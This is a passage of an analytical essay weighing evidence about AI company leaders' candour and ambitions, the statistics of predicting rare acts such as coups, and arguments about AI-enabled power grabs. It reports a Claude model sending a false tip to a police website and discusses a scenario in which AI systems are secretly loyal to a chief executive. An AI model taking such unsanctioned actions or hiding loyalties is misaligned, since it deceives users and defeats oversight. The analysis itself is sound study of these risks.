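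Molo cited eight people, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they did not reach that view separately. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and Toner and McCauley read what Sutskever wrote. The same problem arises when raters have all seen the same news coverage.

The staff's support for Altman is also weak evidence of his honesty. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the vast majority of employees had signed a letter calling for his return. But Sutskever signed it too, at most a few weeks after accusing Altman of constant lying, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Other employees may have had similar reasons. Achiam's testimony is better evidence because it concerns how Altman treated him, but a chief executive could be straightforward with one colleague and mislead another.

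It seems fairly well established that Murati and Sutskever, who both worked closely with Altman, came to distrust what he told them. It is less certain that he deliberately lied, because a leader who avoids conflict, often changes plans and tells people what they want to hear could leave the same impression.

The jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory finding on May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman was honest. Musk said he would appeal and complained that the judge had given people a "free license to loot charities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

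### Musk and the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The evidence about Musk mostly concerns control. In 2017 OpenAI was a small nonprofit that depended heavily on his donations. Its founders had concluded that they needed far more money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is better than humans at most things, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) states that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. It published a message in which Zilis, then Musk's go-between, wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent.

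On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, emailed Musk to object that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes them as saying that Musk had told them he did not want such control, but had shown them during the negotiation that it was "extremely important" to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying he hated the job. They feared he would keep control once AGI was near, whatever he intended in 2017.

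According to a passage reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, OpenAI's purpose was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would create one. The passage expresses the same fear and concludes that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. He told them either to leave and start something of their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. At the trial, he said he had been the largest backer and thought his share of the company should reflect that. He presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Even by Altman's account, Musk said he wanted control only in the early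 days, though Altman added that Musk would not sign a contract limiting it to that period.

Altman also testified that the other founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk suggested passing it to his children. In the version Bloomberg reported, Musk first said he hadn't thought about it much, so the suggestion may have been offhand. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives a similar account, but Altman and OpenAI were both defending themselves against Musk's lawsuit.

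That post shows how a lawyer's choice of quotations can change the impression a document gives. Musk's lawyers had quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but the fuller notes show that he was discussing how to turn it into some kind of corporation. The post also reproduces embarrassing entries from Brockman's journal, including one saying that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI replies that Brockman was worrying about what would happen if the founders accepted Musk's terms and later broke them. It says that they never accepted the terms and that nobody lied to Musk.

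The September email is good evidence of what two close colleagues feared, because they wrote it years before the lawsuit. But they were bargaining with Musk over shares at the time, so they had a reason to describe his demands in alarming terms. Wanting a majority stake is not unusual for a Silicon Valley founder, but this demand was more worrying because everyone involved thought the company might one day build the most powerful technology in history.

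On the same day, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote to Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements during the negotiations. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. When Molo asked about those goals at the trial, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

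### Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

The same deposition covers Sutskever's statement in his memo that Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions unfair but acknowledged that he did not know exactly what they were. He also described a call the weekend after Altman's dismissal in which OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, discussed a merger that would have had Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

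Sutskever did not know which side had proposed the merger, but Reuters reported in November 2023, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei and that he had declined. That account weighs against the suspicion that Amodei was trying to take over a weakened rival.

In a message to staff that *Wired* published in 2025, Amodei said that taking investment from Gulf states would probably enrich dictators, but argued that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier. He had earlier warned against giving authoritarian governments power over AI, and he answered the charge of hypocrisy by distinguishing a purely financial stake from control of the technology. The message is evidence that he will compromise a principle under competitive pressure and tell his staff when he does.

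There is much less evidence about Hassabis. The 2017 email shows that three competitors feared what he might do, but it describes nothing he had done to support that fear. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. The founders may have wanted to limit Google's power, to increase their own, or both.

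Many of Zuckerberg's emails and statements are on record, but few concern AI. In a 2025 antitrust trial, government lawyers cited a 2008 email in which he wrote that "it is better to buy than compete" to argue that Facebook had bought Instagram to remove a rival. Zuckerberg testified that he bought Instagram because it was better at building a camera app. The judge ruled for Meta because the government had not proved that the company still held a monopoly, so this ruling also did not settle the leader's motives. The email is evidence of a harsh attitude to business rivals, but it does not show how he would treat a government.

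### Bad news and dissent inside the companies

How a company treats people who could embarrass it is some evidence of its leaders' candour, though outsiders often can't tell who made the decision. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

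Any company may dismiss people who leak secrets, and one that wanted to silence critics could give the same reason. To judge between these accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages to METR, the rules in force at the time and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke them. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The communications could have had that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

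Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that her team had been particularly concerned about a few companies controlling too much AI capability. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it would dissolve the team. The company offered members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw no opening for the same work and left.

On the day OpenAI announced the firings, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its AI model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In July, for example, a version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in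 detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*.

Publishing the report counts in Anthropic's favour, since outsiders might never have connected the incidents. The delay counts against the company, but if it was unaware of the tip for most of those two months, the delay suggests poor monitoring more than concealment. The dates when staff discovered each incident and told Amodei would be better evidence about his own candour.

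### Leaders who ask for limits on themselves

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

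Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The objection has some force, because a large company can afford audits and waiting periods that might ruin a smaller competitor. But these rules would apply to the largest developers' most advanced work and would let officials stop Amodei's own projects. Someone planning to use AI to seize power would have little reason to want inspections unless he expected to control the inspectors.

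Altman has made similar promises. According to *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026), he said that if AI development had to slow down, he would tell investors that OpenAI was acting "extremely against your financial interest right now". He also said that safety concerns made it a bad time for OpenAI to go public. Such promises are easy to make until the leader has to keep them. The best evidence of restraint would be a leader who accepted a commercially harmful limit before competitors did and kept to it after they refused to follow.

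### Why some leaders look worse on paper

The public would probably not have seen Sutskever's memo or Brockman's journal if Musk had not sued. Sutskever sent the memo in a form meant to disappear, and Brockman wrote the journal for himself. Hassabis has worked inside a large corporation since 2014 and has faced no comparable lawsuit from a co-founder, so his colleagues have had less occasion to testify about him.

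Counting known accusations is a poor way to rank leaders, because some leaders' conduct is exposed more than others'. Suppose two chief executives each mislead a colleague 20 times. If a lawsuit exposes ten of the first executive's deceptions and leaks expose one of the second's, the first will appear more dishonest even though both behaved equally badly.

Fame also leads people to repeat the same accusations. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, describes a long compilation about OpenAI by two watchdog groups, much of it drawn from earlier media reports. A reader who sees the same accusation in a magazine, a book and the compilation may count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

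Many of Altman's accusers are also his competitors. Musk owns xAI, and Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI to found their own companies. Nolan cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* for the claim that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". They had worked with Altman and may have been describing what they saw, but by the time the book appeared they ran his strongest competitor. Testimony from people who founded a rival company because they distrusted their old boss is hard to weigh, since they know him well but have a motive to exaggerate.

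### Evasiveness is not the same as political ambition

The accusations against Altman are mainly about evasiveness, such as telling people different things, leaving facts out and keeping the board at a distance. If they are true, they are a reason to doubt his assurances and to give his overseers their own sources of information. They are weak evidence about whether he wants to rule anyone, because people also mislead their colleagues to avoid arguments, meet a deadline or keep a job.

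Most of the evidence about wanting control concerns companies. Musk sought control of OpenAI in 2017 and made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of it in 2025. Altman also wanted to be chief executive, and returned in 2023 only after three of the four directors who had dismissed him agreed to leave the board. At the trial, Molo pointed out that Altman ran both the company and the foundation that oversees it, and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so," which was evasive, though the question had no good answer.

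Evidence of political ambition is thinner and concerns lawful politics. Altman considered running for governor. Musk went much further, spending more than $250 million to support Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and then helping lead a White House effort to cut federal agencies until he left in May 2025. Courts blocked some of the cuts, but an elected president had given him the role and could take it away. This shows a strong appetite for political influence but doesn't imply a willingness to take power illegally.

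Sutskever testified that the person in charge of AGI would most likely be someone "very good with the way of power", and that a person others would call a saint would find it very hard to get there. He compared the choice to one between politicians. Sutskever, who has worked closely with both Musk and Altman, was making the selection argument, but he presented it as his impression of how the world works and did not accuse either man of planning to seize a government.

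## Why traits predict rare extreme acts poorly

Even if psychologists could measure a leader's character accurately, they would find it hard to predict whether that leader will attempt a power grab. Very few people attempt one, so most of those who look dangerous never will. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it lets people make more correct decisions than they could from the base rate alone. They complained that it was difficult or impossible to tell whether most tests in the clinical literature of the time met this standard.

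### False alarms

Suppose that a test flags 80 percent of the leaders who would attempt a power grab if they had the means, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, and they describe a much better test than any that psychologists use to predict violence. Among 10,000 leaders, the results depend on how many would make the attempt:

| | If 1% would attempt it | If 10% would attempt it |
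|---|---|---|
| Would attempt it, flagged | 80 | 800 |
| Would attempt it, missed | 20 | 200 |
| Would not, wrongly flagged | 990 | 900 |
| Would not, cleared | 8,910 | 8,100 |
| Share of flagged leaders who would attempt it | 7.5% | 47% |

At the 1 percent base rate, the test correctly classifies 89.9 percent of the leaders. Predicting that nobody would attempt a power grab would be correct for 99 percent of them. Even at a 10 percent base rate, that prediction gives slightly fewer errors than the test. The test meets Meehl and Rosen's standard only if more than one leader in nine would attempt a power grab.

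That standard is wrong for a power grab because it counts every error equally, and missing a real plotter could be thousands of times worse than suspecting an innocent executive. At the 1 percent base rate, the test produces about 12 false alarms for each plotter it catches. That is far too many to justify dismissing people, but it might be acceptable if the only consequence were an extra audit.

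Stronger evidence can also overcome a low base rate. The test flags plotters eight times as often as other leaders, so a flag raises the odds that someone is a plotter from 1:99 to 8:99. Flags from two independent tests of the same quality would raise the odds to 64:99, a probability of 39 percent. But personality ratings are rarely independent, because the raters have often seen the same news coverage.

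Direct evidence of a plot could be much more informative than any personality test. If half of all plotters, but only one in 2,000 other leaders, secretly ordered their staff to disable the company's audit logs, discovering such an order would multiply the odds that a leader is plotting by 1,000. That would raise the probability from 1 percent to 91 percent.

### How much a trait raises the risk

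Personality tests give scores rather than a simple yes or no, so it helps to work out how the risk changes with the score. Suppose everyone has some propensity to attempt a power grab, which follows a bell curve, and the top 1 percent make the attempt. Suppose also that a trait such as callousness correlates at 0.3 with this propensity. If both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

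propensity = 0.3 × trait + everything else,

where "everything else" covers circumstances, beliefs, other traits and luck, and has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95.

Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the tendency to commit an extreme act, and only the 1 percent of people with the strongest tendency commit it. On a bell curve, that top 1 percent starts 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Scoring two standard deviations above average on the trait raises a person's expected tendency by 0.6, so other factors must add at least 1.73. That happens about 3.5 percent of the time. For someone with an average score, other factors must add the full 2.33, which happens about 0.7 percent of the time. The high scorer is nearly five times as likely to act, yet about 96 percent of such people never do. Even at three standard deviations above average, a level about one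 person in 740 reaches, the risk is only about 7 percent.

A small risk for each person can add up across a group. If five leaders all score two standard deviations above average and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is about 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for five average leaders. If the same crisis tempted all five, their decisions would tend to coincide, so the chance of at least one attempt would be lower than 16 percent, but several leaders might act together.

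All of these inputs are illustrative. The correlation of 0.3 is close to the 0.34 that Moshagen and colleagues found between dark factor scores and cheating at a coin toss, but nobody has measured a correlation between any trait and power grabs. The 1 percent is a guess too, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Share of people who would act | Risk for an average scorer | Risk for a high scorer | At least one of five average scorers | At least one of five high scorers |
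|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.45% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 4% | 16% |
| 10% | 9% | 24% | 37% | 74% |

Here, a high scorer is someone two standard deviations above average. Someone who knew the five leaders' exact scores but not which row applied could put the chance of at least one attempt anywhere from 2 to 74 percent.

In the model, watching only the most callous people would also miss most of those who act. With a 1 percent base rate, only about one in ten of those who act score more than two standard deviations above average in callousness. The rest score lower, because far more people fall in that range.

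### Why one act is harder to predict than many

In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour across situations, including research from the 1920s on honesty and deceit, and found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Some psychologists concluded that personality could not predict behaviour better than this, and that situations mattered much more. The resulting person–situation debate lasted more than two decades.

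Defenders of personality replied that situations do not predict behaviour especially well either. In 1983, Funder and Ozer reanalysed some of the most famous experiments on the power of situations, according to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter. One was Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Isolating the victim from the participant had an effect on obedience equivalent to a correlation of 0.42, and having the experimenter close by had an effect equivalent to 0.36. A later review found that the typical effect of a situation in social psychology experiments was only 0.21.

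According to the textbook, a correlation of 0.40 is also useful in practice, because by one common conversion it means about 70 percent correct predictions, compared with 50 percent from guessing. This conversion assumes that the outcome happens about half the time, such as whether a new employee does better than average. If instead only 1 percent of people commit an act, and a trait correlates at 0.40 with the propensity to commit it, people in the upper half on the trait have about a 1.8 percent chance of committing it.

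Seymour Epstein replied differently in 1979, arguing that mood, circumstances and chance affect any single act but largely cancel out when researchers average many acts. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes studies in which participants recorded several times a day, over a few weeks, how outgoing, agreeable or conscientious they were being at that moment. The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. Yet a person's average in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their average in another, one of the highest correlations in psychology.

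A simple calculation shows how much averaging helps. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with each of many separate acts, and the acts have nothing else in common. The correlation between the trait and the average of *k* acts is then

0.3√*k* / √(1 + 0.09(*k* − 1)).

If a trait correlates at 0.3 with each single act, and the acts have nothing else in common, it correlates at 0.71 with the average of ten acts and 0.91 with the average of 50. A board could therefore use such a trait to predict quite well how often a chief executive will be rude to staff over the next year, but not whether the executive will be rude at a particular meeting.

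Most people who attempt a power grab do so once, so predicting one is more like predicting how someone will behave in a single meeting. A thousand observations of a leader's past behaviour could establish their level of callousness almost exactly, but callousness would still correlate at only 0.3 with that single act. W. W. Norton also reports that goal-directed behaviour probably depends more on the situation than expressive habits such as speaking volume do.

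A long conspiracy might be somewhat easier to predict than an impulsive crime, because it takes many decisions over months. Someone has to recruit helpers, mislead colleagues and keep going after setbacks, and a persistent, manipulative person may be more likely to do all of this. But these decisions all take place in the same unusual circumstances, so the influence of those circumstances does not average out across them.

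The leader may also never have been in such circumstances. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019), Mischel wrote in 1979 that behaviour seems substantially stable over time but only slightly consistent across situations. Twenty years of predictable conduct as a chief executive are therefore better evidence of how the leader will behave in the next year of that job than of how they would behave given a chance to take over a government.

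### Violence, suicide and terrorism

Psychologists have tried for decades to predict rare or harmful acts, with much better data than anyone has on power grabs. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples with 24,847 people from prisons, psychiatric hospitals and similar settings. It examined nine widely used instruments, including the Psychopathy Checklist. Nearly a quarter of the people offended again over an average of about four years.

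The typical instrument for predicting violence rated people as low, moderate or high risk. Of those rated moderate or high risk, 41 percent later committed violence, only modestly more than the base rate of about 32 percent in a typical sample. The instruments were more useful for identifying safe people, as 91 percent of those rated low risk did not become violent. They rated 92 percent of the people who later committed violence as moderate or high risk, but also 64 percent of those who did not.

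An instrument with the same error rates would be nearly useless for an act that only 1 percent of people commit. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 92 of the 100 future offenders, along with 6,336 people who would not commit the act. A flagged person's risk would be 1.4 percent, compared with 1 percent for the whole group.

Fazel and colleagues conclude that these instruments can "roughly classify individuals at the group level" but cannot safely determine what one person will do. They still recommend the instruments over unstructured clinical opinion, which is less transparent and less reliable. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a newer review by Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), also describes the evidence as mixed.

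Some researchers go further and say that we can learn almost nothing about one person from group statistics. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, give the example of a survey of 500 voters in which 54 percent support one candidate. A forecaster could be fairly confident that the candidate will win, but not that a randomly chosen voter will vote for that candidate. Hart and colleagues calculated margins of error for two instruments used to assess the risk of violence, and found them so wide for individuals that the estimates were "virtually meaningless".

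*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) disputes the statistics behind this claim, and its argument seems stronger. An estimate that a voter has a 54 percent chance of choosing Smith already expresses uncertainty about that voter, and it is useful even though the voter will either choose Smith or not. Insurers use similar estimates to set prices for individual drivers. A 3.5 percent risk that a leader will attempt a power grab would also be meaningful, and alarming, if the estimate were sound, but nobody has the data to calculate it.

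Suicide is a closer comparison because it is much rarer than reoffending. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most of the studies used health records, which machine learning programs could search for complicated patterns that a clinician would miss. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the programs failed to flag more than half of the people who died by suicide, and only about 6 percent of the people they did flag died by suicide.

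Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a program would perform in different populations if a flag were ten times as common among future cases as among other people. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, only 0.1 percent of the people flagged would die by suicide within a year. Among patients who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 16 percent harm themselves again within a year, and 66 percent of those flagged would. The program would distinguish future cases from other people equally well in both groups, but a flagged person's risk would be much higher in the second because the outcome is more common there.

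Some of the studies seemed much more accurate because researchers had chosen samples in which about half the people had harmed themselves. In one study of 218 people, 84 percent of those flagged were real cases. Studies of notorious executives can mislead in the same way. If researchers compare ten convicted executives with ten honest ones and find that eight of the convicted and one of the others are callous, then eight of the nine callous executives are criminals. That proportion is high because half the sample was convicted, and it would be far lower among executives in general.

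Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals stop using risk scores to decide who gets care after self-harm, and instead assess every patient's needs and offer them all effective aftercare. The equivalent for a company would be to apply the same checks to every chief executive, whatever their personality.

Attempts to profile terrorists have had the same base-rate problem. In a country of 50 million adults, a profile that fitted only 1 percent of innocent people would still fit about 500,000 of them, and real profiles are less precise. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone and found no uniform profile. But in 64 percent of the cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to do something of the kind. People's words and actions were more informative than their traits, though the study included only people who became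 terrorists, and many others make threats that they never carry out.

### Coups depend on what other people expect

Coups are the nearest precedent for a power grab. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, counted 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours. He defines a coup attempt as an action by part of the military, police or security forces that is intended to overthrow the government. In those years, 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67 percent in Latin America and 50 percent in Asia had at least one attempt (Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

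Singh argues that a coup is usually a coordination game, in which each officer wants to end up on the same side as the others. He contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger force wins, and an election, in which officers support the side they prefer. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that officers backed the side they thought more likely to win, not necessarily the one they agreed with. This is why plotters often seize a broadcasting station and announce that they are already in control. Singh told WNYC Studios, in *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that such claims are usually premature and are meant "to create self-fulfilling expectations".

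An invented example shows why an officer's character may make little difference. Suppose an officer gains 1 point by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 10 by joining one that fails, loses 1 by staying loyal to a government that falls, and otherwise gains nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is better when

*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > −*p*,

which means when *p* is above 83 percent. A more power-hungry officer, who values a successful coup at 3 points instead of 1, would join at 71 percent. If both officers think the chance is 50 percent, neither joins. If a broadcast convinces them that it is 90 percent, both do. Their characters matter only if their estimate falls between 71 and 83 percent.

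This example concerns followers, but character could matter more for the instigator of a coup, who must act before anyone else has committed to it. The instigator's position also matters. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book, notes that the plotters' rank was related to whether the coup succeeded. Even a very ambitious sergeant would find it harder than a general to make others expect success.

Anderson quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak, who thought coups were unpredictable because they depend on "the political ambitions of a few strategically well placed individuals". That explanation involves position as well as character. Anderson adds that a coup in a country where bloodless coups are normal needs a different explanation from one in a country with a long democratic tradition. The same ambitious colonel might attempt a coup in the first country and run for office in the second.

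### Leaders' backgrounds and war

Personal history does carry some information about what political leaders will do. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. They tested whether military service or membership of a rebel group predicted which leaders would start a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of military force against another state. After adjusting for the country's power, its form of government, recent threats to it and other differences, they estimated the chance of starting a dispute in a given year:

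| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel with military service but no combat | 24% |

Horowitz and Stam suggest that soldiers who never saw combat are comfortable with using force but have not experienced the harm it causes. Former rebels have already chosen a very dangerous course, which suggests that they are unusually willing to take risks. In *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis argue more broadly that life experience shapes leaders' decisions.

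These results are better evidence about leaders than most personality research, because they concern real decisions about the use of force and the leaders' backgrounds are on record. But countries in danger may choose leaders with military experience, and rebels often take power in turbulent times. Horowitz and Stam tried to rule out both explanations, and their results held. Leaders with combat experience seemed considerably more prone to disputes than those who had never served, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The result for rebels was also weaker for full-scale wars than for disputes in general.

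The effects of a leader's background and age also depended on the political system. Leaders with combat experience were not generally more likely to start disputes, but in highly autocratic states they were. Horowitz and Stam report in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, but that the relationship reversed in regimes dominated by one person. Findings about age or combat experience in one kind of system could therefore be wrong for leaders in another.

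Even the highest-risk group in the table had a 76 percent chance of not starting a dispute in a given year, though its odds of starting one were about 2.3 times the baseline. If a background had the same effect on an act with a base rate of 1 percent, it would raise the risk to about 2.3 percent. Horowitz and Stam could detect effects of this size because they had more than 10,000 yearly observations and disputes were common. Nobody could detect such an effect on attempts by company leaders to seize a state.

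### No base rate for AI leaders

Frontier AI developers have existed for only a few years and have had few leaders, none of whom is known to have attempted a power grab. This record is almost uninformative. Under the formula Hart and colleagues used for groups, zero attempts among five leaders is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0 to 43 percent. If there were no attempts among 1,000 comparable leaders, the upper limit would fall to 0.4 percent.

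It is hard to estimate a base rate because it is hard to decide who is comparable. Many people have headed large companies and hardly any have tried to seize a state, but nearly all of them lacked the means. Generals in unstable countries often had the means, and some used them, but they commanded soldiers and worked under weak institutions. Singh's definition of a coup would exclude an attempt by a company leader who had no help from the security forces. Depending on the comparison group, an analyst could defend a base rate well below one in 1,000 or well above one in 100, a larger difference than any plausible personality score would make.

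Opportunity could matter more than character for the same reason. In the model with a correlation of 0.3, an easier or safer route to power would lower the propensity a person needs before acting. If this raised the share of people who would act from 1 to 10 percent, the risk for a person of average callousness would rise from 0.7 to 9 percent. That is more than twice the 3.5 percent risk for a highly callous person under the original conditions.

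Opportunity and character are not entirely separate, because ambitious people look for opportunities and sometimes create them, and holding power may itself make people more selfish. The experiments that Funder and Ozer reanalysed also show that situations in general do not predict behaviour much better than personality does. But those experiments changed fairly mild features of a situation, such as how close an authority figure stood, whereas a person without the means to seize a state cannot do it, whatever their character.

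## Arguments from leaders' character to the risk of an AI power grab

The leader of a technology company could not seize a large state alone today, because soldiers and officials would have to cooperate. Writers who worry about AI power grabs think AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Some are concerned mainly about the position that leaders of AI projects will hold, and others about the kind of person likely to hold it.

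### When a coup needs no supporters

In an April 2025 Forethought essay on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and civil servants can resist or expose them. If AI systems that obeyed one person did the work of soldiers and civil servants, nobody would be left to refuse.

For a company leader, the most relevant route to a power grab is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users while working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation could build the same loyalty into its successors, which an army might eventually buy and deploy.

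The essay implies that a leader's character would matter more if obedient AI replaced human helpers, though it does not discuss personality. Suppose a plot needs ten human helpers, each with an independent, even chance of refusing and exposing it. Only about one plot in 1,000 would go unexposed. If a cautious leader has a 1 percent chance of starting a plot and an ambitious one has a 5 percent chance, the chance of an unexposed plot is about 1 in 100,000 for the cautious leader and 1 in 20,000 for the ambitious one. With AI in place of the helpers, the chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. The ambitious leader is five times as dangerous in both cases, but the difference is large enough to worry about only if no human helpers are needed.

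An AI workforce would also change which traits help a leader seize power. In an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that leaders who try to centralise power have to offer their supporters an ideology and plausible justifications, which limits how brazen they can be. Someone with an AI workforce would need less charm and could ignore what supporters wanted. They could even replace their closest allies after taking power, leaving the country dependent on one person's wishes, perhaps indefinitely.

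### Do dark traits lead people to power?

The best-known argument from character is in Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, to the dark triad, and call people with very high levels of any of these traits malevolent. They argue that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were malevolent, and that a similar person who controlled advanced AI might rule permanently.

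This argument is based on leaders who became notorious, so it can't show how often malevolent people gain power or how often they cause disasters. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians probably notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also call the evidence that malevolent leaders make wars and weak institutions more likely "fairly weak".

They accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly done more damage than individual personalities, but note that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and caused far less harm. The comparison suggests that personality matters, but Stalin rose to power after a revolution and civil war, while his successors inherited an established state. Violent and unstable times may both produce atrocities and help ruthless people rise. The comparison also concerns autocracies, where leaders face less resistance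 than they would in a company with an independent board.

The later post *What is malevolence?* breaks the argument into three steps: people with dark traits want power more, are better at getting it and are more likely to keep it. Its case for these steps is "mostly based on first-principles reasoning" about what effects the traits should have, because there is little direct evidence about leaders.

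The first step has the most support. The post cites a 2019 study by Houston in which narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism were all associated with a stronger motivation to gain power. This fits Mahadevan and Jordan's finding that people high in dark triad traits want more status. But wanting a promotion, or even a seat in parliament, is very different from wanting to overthrow a government.

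For the second step, the post argues that manipulative people can plan and deceive, that callous people feel fewer moral limits, and that narcissists make good first impressions. It also cites a study of 1,526 people in which narcissism had a weak positive relationship with supervising others at work, but the participants rated themselves. Other workplace evidence is no stronger, since narcissists' advantage in becoming leaders seems to come from extraversion, and psychopathy scores did not predict rank among the managers Babiak studied.

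Politicians are a closer comparison. The post cites dark factor scores for German parliamentary candidates that were 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students' on a five-point scale. That would be a large difference, but the candidates answered only six questions, and students are a poor substitute for the general public.

The third step has hardly any direct support. The post cites research that links dark traits to career success, but a successful career can include many short jobs. The post also notes that people may turn against narcissists once they know them better.

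Even if all three steps failed, some leaders would still have dark traits, because some people in every large group do. About 3 percent of the people who took a dark factor survey online gave answers that, according to the post, would be concerning in someone with influence over very powerful AI. If five AI leaders were no different from these respondents, the chance that at least one would give such answers would be about 14 percent. But the respondents chose to take the survey, so they may not be typical of the public. Very few people who give such answers would attempt a coup.

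80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* summarises Althaus and Baumann's case, and is written for readers choosing a career. It says that working on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But 80,000 Hours rates the problem only "sometimes recommended", because it knows of fewer opportunities to make a large difference here than on its top priorities.

### Reasons to expect restraint

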